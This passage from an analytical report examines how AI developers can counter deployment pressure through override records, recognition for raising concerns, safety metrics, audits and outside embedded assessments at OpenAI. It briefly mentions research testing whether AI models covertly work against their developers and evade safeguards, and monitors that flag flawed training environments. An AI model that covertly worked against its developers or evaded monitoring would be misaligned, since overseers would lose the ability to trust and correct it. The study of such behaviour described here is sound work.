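In 2020, the peak year, many officials supported emergency spending but couldn't sign it off under the normal rules because they had no time to establish that it was good value. The peak therefore doesn't mean that ministers had become reckless. A rise in override records at an AI developer could be equally hard to interpret. It might show growing pressure to launch, but it might also mean that staff are logging more concerns or that required tests can't keep up with new models.

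The requirement to justify an override doesn't stop a determined minister. In June 2015 Richard Heaton, the top official at the Cabinet Office, objected to a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company because he doubted it was good value. Two ministers directed him to pay it. The charity received the money at the end of July and closed on 5 August.

Counting published ministerial directions can't show how often the need for a written direction changes a decision. If a minister drops a plan because a direction would be embarrassing, there is no direction to count. If officials threatened to ask for a direction 50 times and ministers gave way 30 times, outsiders would see only 20 directions and might conclude that ministers always get what they want. An AI developer can avoid this problem by logging the concerns that led a decision owner to delay or change a launch, as well as those that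 ended in an override.

A written objection can also help long after the decision. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the official in charge of Britain's overseas aid, objected to spending £234 million on the Pergau dam in Malaysia, which he regarded as a bad use of the aid budget. Ministers directed him to go ahead. The auditor disclosed the disagreement in 1993, campaigners took the government to court, and in 1994 the High Court ruled the funding unlawful. The record hadn't changed the ministers' decision, but it gave other people what they needed to challenge it. This depended on an auditor and a court outside the ministers' control, and an override record that stays inside a company gets no such independent scrutiny unless the company arranges it.

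### The FDA's approval of eteplirsen

A decision by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is closer to a product launch. In September 2016 the agency approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. People with the disease make almost none of the protein dystrophin. In one small study, the average level in 12 patients rose from 0.16% of normal to 0.44% after 48 weeks of treatment.

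The FDA's reviewers thought this increase was too small to make a benefit likely, and outside advisers had voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval, a faster route that relies on early signs of benefit. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, overruled the reviewers. She wrote in her decision that even a small increase was reasonably likely to help patients who had no other treatment. Ellis Unger, a senior reviewer, appealed. An internal board examined the dispute, and about two months after the appeal the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock's judgement.

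The agency published the file, so readers can compare both sides' arguments. It suggests that before the reviewers finished their written reviews, Woodcock had told them she intended to approve the drug. If so, she wrote her memo after committing herself, and Lerner and Tetlock would expect a written reason at that stage to produce self-justification. The file also records her concern that without an approval the manufacturer, Sarepta, might not have enough money to keep developing similar drugs. That is a commercial reason to approve the drug, though supporters could also call it a concern for future patients.

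The approval required Sarepta to run a further trial to confirm that the drug helped patients, with results due by 2021. At the end of 2024 the company still hadn't reported them, and the drug was still on sale. The written record made the condition public but didn't make anyone enforce it. The expiry date in an override record is meant to prevent that.

The directions and the approval suggest that a powerful person who feels strongly about a decision will usually sign. But we can't tell from them what the same people would have done if they hadn't had to write anything.

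### Anthropic's dismissed flags

The nearest evidence from an AI developer concerns much smaller decisions, in which Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed flags on flawed training environments as false alarms. In its August 2026 account, Anthropic doesn't say how many flags the reviewers dismissed, how many of those dismissals were wrong, or whether reviewers had to write down a reason.

The situation is more like responding to prescribing alerts than deciding on a launch. Reviewers had to judge a steady stream of warnings, some of them false, and haste alone could explain the mistakes.

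When Anthropic published its account, it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expected to work more closely with the people who build the environments to make its systems more precise. The medical evidence suggests that it needs both changes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and the monitors flag 90 of those along with 10% of the 900 sound ones. Reviewers then see 180 flags, half of them false alarms, and may get used to dismissing them. If the monitors still caught the 90 flawed environments but wrongly flagged only 2% of the sound ones, reviewers would see 108 flags, and 83% would be correct. With stricter criteria but no better monitors, reviewers would still have to justify dismissing 90 false alarms.

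It is too early to tell whether the changes have worked. The case shows that careless dismissals can happen at an AI developer with a strong interest in finding these faults, but it provides no evidence on whether a written justification would have prevented them.

### From prescriptions to model releases

The antibiotic trial's results would probably carry over quite well to Anthropic's flags. In both cases one person makes a small decision many times, can easily reverse it and has little personal stake in the answer. Having to give a reason that others can see could change the decision because the person has no strong motive to override.

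Deciding on a major release differs from prescribing an antibiotic in several ways. A clinician who declines to prescribe may disappoint a patient, whereas a release manager who owns shares may lose money by delaying a launch. Writing two pages is trivial by comparison, so the requirement can deter a decision owner only because other people will read the justification or because of what the owner notices while writing it. Release decisions also develop over months and involve many people, so the company may have booked the computing power and briefed the press by the time anyone asks for a reason.

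Clinicians in the trial also had an unusually clear guideline to compare their decisions with. A failed test is nearly as clear if the pass mark was agreed in advance. A tester's feeling that a model is slightly off is much vaguer, so a decision owner who writes well can give a respectable reason for ignoring it. OpenAI could have done this for GPT-4o in April 2025 by citing its favourable A/B tests.

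Having to write a justification is most likely to change routine decisions, such as dismissing a flag, skipping a test or extending an exception. For a large launch, it is more likely to change the conditions of the release than whether it goes ahead. A decision owner who has to name the safeguards and the conditions for reversal may find that some of them don't exist yet, and agree to a smaller release. That would be a useful result, but this is a prediction based on how the record works, and no study has measured the effect.

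Developers could easily test, on small decisions, whether having to justify an override changes what people decide. For a randomly chosen half of 400 flags, a company could require a written reason for any override, then have a second reviewer check every decision without knowing which half it came from. If the requirement cut wrong decisions from 20% to 10%, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting it. But if the company split 40 disputed launches the same way, and the requirement cut the share going ahead from 50% to 25%, the result would be statistically significant well under half the time. Few developers have 40 disputed launches to study, and by the time one did, its models, staff and competitors would have changed.

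## Using the three mechanisms together

A safety concern changes a release only if someone raises it and the decision owner then acts on it. Public credit mainly affects whether people raise concerns, and an override record mainly affects whether the decision owner acts on them, so each can make the other more useful. Safety metrics can help or hurt at either step, and a badly chosen one can cancel nearly everything the other two mechanisms achieve.

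### A two-step calculation

Suppose staff at a developer notice 100 real safety problems over a few years. They raise 50 of them, and 20 of those concerns (40%) stop or change a release. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

| Arrangement | Concerns raised | Share that take effect | Concerns that take effect | Concerns raised in vain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |
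| Recognition | 70 | 40% | 28 | 42 |
| Override record | 50 | 70% | 35 | 15 |
| Recognition and override record | 70 | 70% | 49 | 21 |
| Override record and a metric that penalises open concerns | 30 | 70% | 21 | 9 |

Recognition alone adds 8 effective concerns and the record alone adds 15, for a sum of 23, but using both adds 29. The extra 6 come from the 20 concerns that staff raise only because of the recognition, because the record raises each one's chance of taking effect by 30 percentage points.

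The last row shows what happens if the company also cuts managers' bonuses for every concern still open at launch. Managers could fix problems faster, but they could also let their teams know that new concerns are unwelcome. If staff then raise only 30 concerns, 21 take effect, one more than with no mechanism. If they raised fewer than 29, the company would be worse off than with no mechanism. Its executives might not notice, because there would be fewer open concerns and the share taking effect would still be 70%.

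These results depend on the extra concerns being as serious and as well supported as the ones staff already raised, and on decision owners having enough time to consider every concern. The results also depend on the record not changing how willing people are to speak up, and on recognition not changing how decision owners respond.

The assumption about time is probably the weakest, because recognition will attract false alarms as well as real concerns. The extra work could lead decision owners to act on a smaller share of the real ones. If the share falls from 70% to 61%, about 43 concerns take effect, and the combined gain is only the sum of the two separate gains. At 50%, 35 take effect, and the company would have done as well with the record alone. A company that encourages more reports therefore has to give reviewers more time to read them. The assumption about willingness could also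 be wrong, but in a way that helps. If staff raise 80 concerns because they see that concerns now get answers, 56 take effect.

The calculation begins with the number of problems staff have already noticed. A well-chosen process measure, such as the share of required tests finished, can increase that number. If better testing raised it from 100 to 130, the number of effective concerns would rise by 6 at a company with neither recognition nor records, and by about 15 at a company with both.

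### Evidence from steel mills and health care

The best evidence that management practices can reinforce one another comes from American steel mills. Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1995), in *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*, found that coherent sets of new personnel practices raised productivity substantially, while practices adopted in isolation had no effect. They studied finishing lines, where a small crew runs a continuous sheet of steel through the same process in every mill. This similarity makes the effect of management easier to isolate than in most industries.

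In *Old Dogs and New Tricks*, Ichniowski and Shaw (1995) followed 36 production lines for about five years on average. They measured uptime, the share of scheduled hours that a line actually ran, and compared it with uptime on traditional lines that had none of the new practices.

| Practices on the line | Extra uptime, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Regular communication with workers, and work teams with low participation | 2.4 |
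| Regular training, teams with high participation, and some other practices | 3.6 |
| The full set, including incentive pay, careful hiring, flexible jobs and job security | 6.2 |

Moving from the second group to the full set added 2.6 points, more than twice the gain from moving from the first group to the second. Ichniowski and Shaw estimate that the full set was worth about $173,000 a month to one line.

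The figure for the full set is less certain than the other two. Only about four of the 36 lines had all the practices in 1992, and no line switched to the full set during the study, so the 6.2-point figure comes from comparing different lines. Several lines moved to one of the smaller sets, and their uptime rose by about the amounts in the table while their workers and equipment stayed the same.

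Job security helps explain why sets worked better. Workers often know things about a line that their managers don't, and problem-solving teams can collect that knowledge. But workers may keep quiet if they or a colleague could lose their job over a good idea. Similarly, a tester who could win an award for raising a concern may still keep quiet if they fear being fired for it.

Research in health care has been much less favourable to combinations. *Are multifaceted interventions more effective than single-component interventions* (Squires, Sullivan and colleagues, 2014) examined 25 systematic reviews of attempts to change how clinicians work, and found "no compelling evidence" that interventions with several parts did better than those with one.

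Three of the reviews tested the question statistically. One covered 208 studies of interventions with between one and seven parts and found no relationship between the number of parts and the size of the effect. A smaller review of medical imaging found none either. In the third, computer reminders alone improved care by a median of 5.7% compared with usual practice, but adding reminders to another intervention improved it by only 1.9% more. This suggests that the parts overlapped. It doesn't mean the combinations did worse overall, because the 1.9% excludes whatever the other intervention had already achieved.

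The other comparisons were weaker. Eight reviews compared combined and single interventions directly. Half found combinations generally effective, and half found mixed or poor results. Most of this evidence came from counting favourable studies, which gives a tiny effect as much weight as a large one. Squires and colleagues also point out that researchers have no agreed way to count an intervention's parts, so they may disagree about whether it is single or combined.

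The two bodies of evidence may differ because the steel practices removed different obstacles, while many combinations in health care probably addressed the same one. In the invented example, recognition leads staff to raise 20 of the 50 concerns they would otherwise have withheld. A second scheme that led them to raise the same share of the remaining 30 would add only 12 more. Staff would then raise 82 concerns, but without an override record only about 33 would take effect, compared with 49 when recognition is combined with a record.

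Part of the difference may also come from how researchers gathered the evidence. Steel companies chose their own practices, and the best-run lines may have been the ones that adopted the full set, which would exaggerate its benefit. Many of the health care studies were randomised trials, which avoid that problem. But researchers may design more elaborate interventions for habits that are harder to change, which would make combinations look less effective than they are.

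The kind of work matters too. *Insider Econometrics* (Ichniowski and Shaw, 2009) describes a later study of problem-solving teams in a different type of steel mill. Teams raised productivity more on lines that made complex products than on lines that made basic ones. All the lines with the most complex products had adopted teams, compared with 23% of those with the simplest. Testing a new AI model is more like making a complex product than a basic one, so there is some reason to expect combinations to help. The antibiotic trial was too small to show whether accountable justification works better in combination.

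An AI developer should therefore check which step each new mechanism would improve, and be sceptical of a second mechanism aimed at the same step. The multiplication in the example is a reasonable guide to which mechanisms to combine, but how much the combination would help is much less certain.

### Harmful pairings

Some combinations of these mechanisms do harm even if each is sensible alone. One is scoring managers on how few overrides they sign, which is tempting because an override looks like a safety failure. Managers can lower the number by fixing faults, but it's quicker to persuade a tester to withdraw a concern, get a reviewer to call it minor, or go ahead without writing a record, and the score improves just as much.

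The company can instead score managers on whether every unresolved concern had a record before the decision, and whether the team met the conditions in that record. It can still limit the number of overrides, as long as going over the limit only sends the next one to the board and doesn't cost the manager money.

Awarding prizes by the number of catches is also harmful. Staff can split one fault across several reports, report trivial faults, or hide a promising lead from a colleague who might claim it first. The many minor reports then take up time that reviewers need for serious concerns.

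*The Contingent Effect of Management Practices* (Blader, Gartenberg and Prat, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on a similar conflict at a large American transport company. The company was fitting its trucks with electronic recorders that measured how well each driver drove. It had also begun a programme to encourage teamwork and give employees more say, which had reached only some sites. Showing drivers how they ranked against their colleagues improved their performance at sites the programme hadn't reached, but worsened it at sites the programme had reached.

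An AI developer that asks staff to help one another find faults is in a similar position to the sites with the teamwork programme. Rankings may harm it even more, because testers write their own reports and could inflate their results more easily than the drivers, whose scores came from a recorder.

Prizes can also change why people report faults. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polania-Reyes, 2012) surveyed fifty experiments and found that incentives often affect people's ethical and social motives, weakening them more often than strengthening them. An engineer who used to report faults out of a sense of duty may start to wonder whether a small fault is worth reporting.

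Developers should recognise a few confirmed cases chosen for their importance, publish no totals or rankings, and treat all the symptoms of one underlying fault as a single case. So that people can share a lead without losing credit, the announcement should name everyone who helped, including the colleague who passed on the first hint, unless they prefer to stay anonymous.

The third pairing, which uses override records as evidence against the people who wrote them, may do the most lasting damage, because decision owners who could lose pay over an honest record will write less honest ones. Objectors are also vulnerable, since a manager could search old records for concerns that turned out to be wrong and use them to call a tester unreliable. No experiment like the one with the truck drivers has tested this, but the steelworkers' need for job security suggests that fear of such uses would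 matter.

A company can prevent this with a written rule on how it may use the records. The people who decide on pay should learn only whether a record was complete and on time, and whether the team met its conditions. Penalties should still depend on conduct, such as inventing evidence or ignoring a condition for reversal, not on whether an honest estimate proved wrong.

Someone may keep honest records and still repeatedly make bad decisions. The company has to be able to remove that person's authority to approve releases. It can ask people outside the management chain to review a whole series of the person's decisions, using only what was known at the time of each and considering the risks declined as well as those accepted. If the person then moves to a different job without losing pay, colleagues have less reason to hide things in their own records. The company should tell staff that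 it can't promise protection from courts or regulators.

### The order of introduction

No study has tested the order in which an AI developer should introduce these mechanisms. The example and the evidence on each mechanism suggest this sequence:

1. Stop counting launches in promotion decisions, and publish the protections for people who raise concerns or sign override records.
2. Start the override rule, with deadlines for answering concerns.
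3. After two or three releases, begin to recognise people publicly for preventing safety problems.
4. Collect the safety metrics from the beginning, but wait until the company has seen them over several releases before including them in performance reviews.
5. Tie pay to the measures that have proved hard to game.

Changing the promotion criteria comes first because it reduces deployment pressure without requiring any measure of safety. The protections must be in place before anyone signs a record, since a single early case of retaliation would be hard to undo.

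The override record should come before recognition because people soon stop raising concerns if nothing happens. With recognition alone, staff in the example raise 42 concerns in vain, compared with 30 before. Many of those speaking up for the first time would conclude that it was pointless, and might be harder to persuade a second time. If the record comes first, recognition still brings in 20 more concerns, but staff raise a total of 21 in vain. The early records also give the recognition panel evidence of what would have shipped.

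Tying pay to metrics comes last because mistakes there do the most harm. If the company had both recognition and records and then added a metric that cut the number of concerns raised from 70 to 30, the number taking effect would fall from 49 to 21. A trial period without money attached will show which measures are vague, noisy or easy to misread, but it won't reveal every way to game them, since people have less reason to try.

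The steel research suggests a risk in introducing the mechanisms one at a time. Ichniowski and Shaw explain that when practices depend on one another, a company that tries only one or two may see no benefit and return to its old ways. An executive who judged the whole system by the first few override records might also give up on it. The company should therefore commit to the full sequence and its dates in advance. Steel lines that adopted only some of the practices did run better than traditional ones, so the early steps may well bring some benefit on their own.

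It also helps to start where habits are weakest. According to Ichniowski and Shaw, the only older finishing lines to adopt the innovative practices were ones that had shut down temporarily and restarted under new owners. Other old lines would probably have gained as much, but changing how people there worked would have cost too much. An AI developer would do well to start with a newly formed product team, or with one that has just had a serious incident and expects change.

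### Internal incentives and outside enforcement

Some critics doubt that any arrangement inside a company can withstand deployment pressure. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that the gap between releasing AI systems and making sure they are safe "is structural and cannot be closed through internal evaluations alone". Both have experience with this kind of testing from their time in OpenAI's network of external red-teamers.

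Williams and Scurrell's first reason is that a developer profits from releasing its models, so it designs tests to confirm that a model is ready instead of looking as hard as it can for failures. They also argue that internal red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who may not foresee how a child or an older person with failing memory would respond to a chatbot. Finally, developers test before release, but some harms, such as dependence on an AI companion, build up over months of use. They point out that aircraft makers cannot certify their own designs, drug companies have to monitor their products after approval, and outside auditors check companies' accounts.

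Two of these arguments would hold even if everyone at the company had perfect incentives. In the two-step example, recognition and override records can affect only problems that someone has noticed. If nobody on the team can imagine how a lonely teenager will use the product, rewarding people who speak up won't help.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which one developer supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, and those businesses bear the cost of accidents. The developer can charge more for a safer model, but bargaining leaves part of the benefit with its customers. Suppose extra safety training costs the developer $6 million and saves its customers $10 million. If the developer can recover only half of that saving through higher fees, it loses $1 million on the training and may decide not to do it.

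In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety increases investment, though a strict minimum lowers profits and could drive the developer out of the market. The model covers ordinary errors such as bad advice, not catastrophic risks. The underlying problem could well be worse for a catastrophe, because many victims would have no contract with the developer. Internal incentives can't make a company's owners want safer goals, though they can make staff care more about the safety goals the company already has.

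Supporters of a veto would let a safety team or an outside body stop a release even if the chief executive wants to go ahead. This has a clear advantage over an override record, because even with both recognition and records, 21 of the 70 concerns that staff raise in the example have no effect. That may be tolerable if the worst result is rude answers, but not if one of the 21 concerns is about biological weapons.

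A veto can only stop problems that its holder hears about, though. If staff raise 50 of the 100 concerns and the veto holder acts on all of them, the result is almost the same as the 49 that take effect with recognition and records. Combining the veto with recognition would raise the number that take effect to 70. But if staff became more reluctant to speak because any concern could stop a launch, and raised only 40, the veto would do worse than recognition and records. An internal veto also depends on the holder's independence, since a chief executive who can replace the head of safety can usually overcome an objection.

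Outside enforcement has similar limits. Regulators and auditors get much of their information about a company from its own documents and staff, so they too depend on people being willing to record bad news. Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that companies could capture outside evaluators and that audits can become a formality. They leave it to future research to measure how many more failures a company would find by combining internal and external evaluation. Their case is persuasive, but it still relies on analogy with other industries.

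The critics are right that a decision owner under commercial pressure shouldn't be able to accept a catastrophic risk simply by writing down a reason. For such risks, a developer needs its list of blocking concerns and someone outside the company who can check that it obeys the list. Moderate and reversible harms are much more numerous, and no regulator could review every decision about them, so preventing them will depend mostly on internal incentives. The two approaches also work better together, because an outside evaluator who can read the override records has more time to look for harms that nobody inside the company thought of.

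## Checking that the system works

A developer can have safety scores, awards and many override records without any of them ever changing a decision. Auditors, board members and employees can look for signs that the system is working, most usefully in material that nobody produced for an auditor, such as test logs and chat messages.

### Signs in the company's own files

| Sign | What it can show | What it can't show |
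|---|---|---|
| Concerns logged per release | A sudden fall, which needs an explanation | Whether the models improved or staff went quiet |
| Share of concerns overridden | Near 100%, that the record is probably a formality | Whether a low share means caution, trivial concerns or missing records |
| Time from record to launch | Whether anyone had time to read the record and appeal | Whether the decision owner had an open mind |
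| Records written after the decision | That the written reasons had no influence | That the other records did have some |
| Conditions met or missed | Whether anyone enforces the promises in a record | Whether the promises were demanding |
| Promotions of people who delayed a launch | An extreme pattern, such as no promotions at all | A moderate penalty, because there are few cases |
| Anonymous staff surveys | How many people say they withheld a concern | What the people who didn't answer think |

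An auditor should start by looking for missing override records. Required tests leave dated results, so the auditor can list every release that went ahead after a failed or skipped test and check whether each has an override record. If there are 15 such releases and only 9 records, decision owners broke the rule at least six times. This check works even if everyone on the team was too afraid to complain.

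The date typed on a record proves little, but the document system also logs when the file was created and edited. The auditor can compare those times with the message telling staff that the launch was on, or with the day the press team booked its announcement. If the decision owner signed 40 minutes before launch, the objector could not have used a one-day right of appeal before the launch. A late signature can still be innocent, since the two sides may have argued for weeks and written up the result at the end. An early signature can also mislead. Janet Woodcock, for example, seems to have written her memo on eteplirsen after making up her mind.

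Conditions are easier to check if the record states them as numbers. In the invented record for Helen Marsh's agent, the limit was 20 unauthorised actions in a day. An auditor can search the deployment logs for days above 20 and see whether the on-call engineer withdrew the agent. If there were two such days and the agent stayed in service on both, the condition had no effect.

The auditor should interpret promotion figures more cautiously. Suppose ten people delayed a launch over three years, and 40% of comparable colleagues won promotion in that time. If delaying a launch did no harm to a career, there would still be about a 38% chance that three or fewer of the ten would win promotion, so three promotions would not be evidence of punishment. The chance that none would win promotion is less than 1%. The auditor should include people who have left the company, because they may be the ones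 who suffered most.

A survey should ask about something specific, such as whether the person noticed a safety problem in the past six months and didn't log it. A general question like "Do you feel comfortable raising concerns?" invites polite answers. Missing replies also make the result uncertain. If 18 people in a team of 30 reply and two say they withheld a concern, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 47%, depending on the other 12.

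Frightened staff may lie even in an anonymous survey, but an old technique can protect them. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" incriminates nobody because it may have come from the coin. If 120 of 200 people say yes, the coin accounts for about 100 of those answers. The other 20 come from the roughly 100 people who told the truth, so the estimated rate is 20%. The coin adds noise, so the plausible range runs from about 6% to 34%. This range widens as the group gets smaller, so the method suits a whole company better than one team.

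An employee with no access to these files can still check one launch they know well. They can see whether the log contains the objection they remember, in the objector's own words, and whether the reply to it came before the decision.

### Estimating how many concerns staff never log

The number of logged concerns is of little use without an estimate of how many should have been logged. Ecologists use capture-recapture to solve a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and the method also works for safety concerns.

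Suppose the internal log for a year's releases lists 24 problems. People who haven't seen the log then review the same releases, reading test results and chat messages and interviewing staff in private. They find 20 problems that someone should have logged, and 12 of these are in the log. If the 20 are a fair sample of all the problems, the log contains about 60% of the total, which is therefore about 24 / 0.6 = 40. The two lists together contain 32 different problems, so about eight are on neither.

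A year later the log holds only eight concerns. The second re-review again finds 20 problems, but only four are in the log. The estimated total is 8 × 20 / 4 = 40, the same as before, and the log now contains 20% of it. The log shrank because recording got worse, though an executive might take the drop as a sign of safer models.

These estimates are rough because the numbers are small. The log's share could plausibly have been anywhere from 39% to 78% in the first year and from 8% to 42% in the second. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time, so the decline is probably real.

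The method assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that a problem in the log is no more or less likely than any other to turn up in the re-review. This is rarely quite true, because some problems are easy for everyone to see. Suppose there are 60 problems, 20 obvious and 40 subtle. Staff log 90% of the obvious ones and 15% of the subtle ones, for a total of 24. The re-review finds 60% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, for a total of 20. On average the lists share 12 problems, as in the first year, so the formula again gives a total of 40. The log then appears to contain 60% of the problems, when it actually contains 40%.

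Reviewers who read the log first cause the same bias, because they tend to rediscover what is in it. If they concentrate on areas the log neglects, the estimate will be too high. An overlap of six, for example, would raise it to 80. Failing to recognise that two descriptions refer to the same fault also inflates the estimate. In practice underestimates seem more likely, so a company should assume that its log is less complete than the formula suggests. Comparing one year's figure with another's is safer than trusting either, provided the company does the re-review in the same way each time.

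Outsiders sometimes supply the second list. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI. No court has tested that claim, but the company's board could check how many of the 80 had led someone to log a concern. If the state took most of the 80 from OpenAI's own files, the overlap would make the log look more complete than it is.

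### The assessors inside OpenAI

A re-review is more credible if the company doesn't employ the reviewers. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders also need to see more than the finished model, because many risks depend on the procedures, controls and norms around it. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

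On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi describes the terms in detail.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the models, the data and the staff |
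| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run, where METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | Six weeks, and no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

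Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot remove material merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. These terms look better than some earlier ones. In June, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

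The rules on information from employees are much tighter. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest whom to interview but can speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish information from these discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

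These rules may do little harm to a study of model behavior, since the assessors can rerun a test, but they would badly weaken a check on deployment pressure. If a manager talks a tester out of logging a concern, the only evidence may be the tester's account, and OpenAI would have to confirm it before anyone could publish it. Testers would also have to speak with their employer's knowledge, only weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute about outside contacts.

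Many safety researchers think the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointing out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An auditor of override records would need those messages because they show when people actually made a decision. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support much of the magazine's criticism.

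OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Some caution is reasonable, since assessors with full access could leak anything they read. But the company has so far delivered only a narrow version of Altman's broad promise. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, said that in his last week at the company he saw outside assessors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why the company was negotiating at all.

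The dispute grew in December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Both are short reports from minor outlets, and Apollo's own reports should settle the matter. The agreed questions covered training, testing and internal use, so if Meinke is right, OpenAI has dropped most of the assignment.

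As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is the biggest gap for anyone judging the three mechanisms. The closest thing to such a check is a second visit of about eight weeks that Transluce and OpenAI intend for early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results inform release decisions. That visit would be a good time to ask for the override records, if there are any.

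The current assessments could still help estimate how many concerns went unlogged. If METR finds 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the training run, OpenAI can count how many its staff had already logged. But METR will see the company's monitoring records for that run, which would make the two lists less independent. METR should do at least part of its search before opening those records.

Outside reviewers also need time to read the records. The team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days on site and delegated much of its reading to AI agents. One member said the agents' summaries were often wrong or missing key details. Outsiders re-reviewing a year's chat messages would have the same problem.

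A board that wants to know whether its override rule works would do better to commission a separate audit. The auditor should choose which launches to examine, see the original file histories, and interview anyone in private without telling management who spoke. The auditor could then publish totals without names. Governments can do some of this checking too, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains how California's law relies on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Whoever does the audit should therefore ask a year later which releases changed because of it.

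### The AI Safety Index

People with no access can consult a public scorecard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts read the evidence on each company and award grades, which the institute averages.

The section on governance and accountability has four indicators. One covers the company's structure and mandate. The other three cover whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and the company's reporting culture and track record. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. A separate section on safety frameworks includes an indicator for how companies govern risk.

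No indicator focuses on pay, promotion or how often leaders override a safety concern. But the reviewers did recommend that OpenAI's leadership lose its power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, which goes further than requiring a written reason for overruling it.

The index relies heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Its evidence consists of public material and a survey that five of the nine companies answered, and almost half the survey's questions concern whistleblowing policies. The four companies with the highest governance grades all answered. They may well be better governed, but they also gave the reviewers more information. Z.ai answered too and still failed, so answering wasn't enough to earn a good grade.

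Public material sometimes contradicts a company's documents. The reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. This kind of evidence appears only after a dispute becomes public, so it would miss a company that silences people more discreetly. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C grade doesn't account for the Hugging Face break-in or the dismissals.

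The index helps identify companies that have published almost nothing about how they govern themselves, but it can't show whether a well-written override rule works in practice.

### A trial with staggered start dates

None of these checks can establish that a mechanism caused an improvement. A company that introduces awards everywhere in January and sees more concerns raised by June can't tell whether the awards, a worrying new model or a scandal at a competitor caused the increase. In the antibiotic trial, prescribing fell a lot even in the control practices.

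A company can solve this by drawing lots to decide when each team starts. Every team gets the mechanism in the end, which makes the trial easier to defend to staff than one that leaves half of them out. Suppose a developer has 24 teams that train, test or release models, already has an override rule, and wants to know whether recognition leads people to log more concerns. It could start the teams in three groups:

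| Teams | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First eight | Without | With | With | With |
| Second eight | Without | Without | With | With |
| Third eight | Without | Without | Without | With |

In the second and third quarters, some teams have recognition and others don't, but all face the same news, competitors and company-wide pressure. A lottery sets the order because managers who volunteer to go first probably run teams where people already speak up.

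Awards could fill the log with trivial concerns, so the trial should measure results by planted faults rather than by the number of concerns logged. A red team could plant six realistic faults per team each quarter, count how many staff log, and remove them all before release. The red team shouldn't know which teams have recognition, or it might make the faults easier to find for some teams.

Suppose recognition raises the share of planted faults that staff log from 50% to 70%, and teams typically already differ by about 10 percentage points. The trial would then have just over an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the share rose only to 60%, the chance would be about 30%. A developer with nine teams would probably miss even the larger improvement, so smaller companies would need to run the trial jointly.

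Serious incidents are too rare to use as the outcome measure, since all 24 teams together might have only about five a year. Staff may also change teams or hear about the awards from colleagues, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

The company could test the override rule in the same way before recognition begins, by measuring how many logged faults lead the decision owner to change or delay a release. Because only logged faults would count, this version needs more teams or more planted faults. Even with more data, the test could overstate the rule's effect, because a decision owner who suspects that a fault is planted can expect a delay of a day at most, and may accept it much more readily than when a real concern threatens a launch date. The red team can reduce this problem by revealing which faults it planted only after the decision owner has committed to a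 decision in writing.

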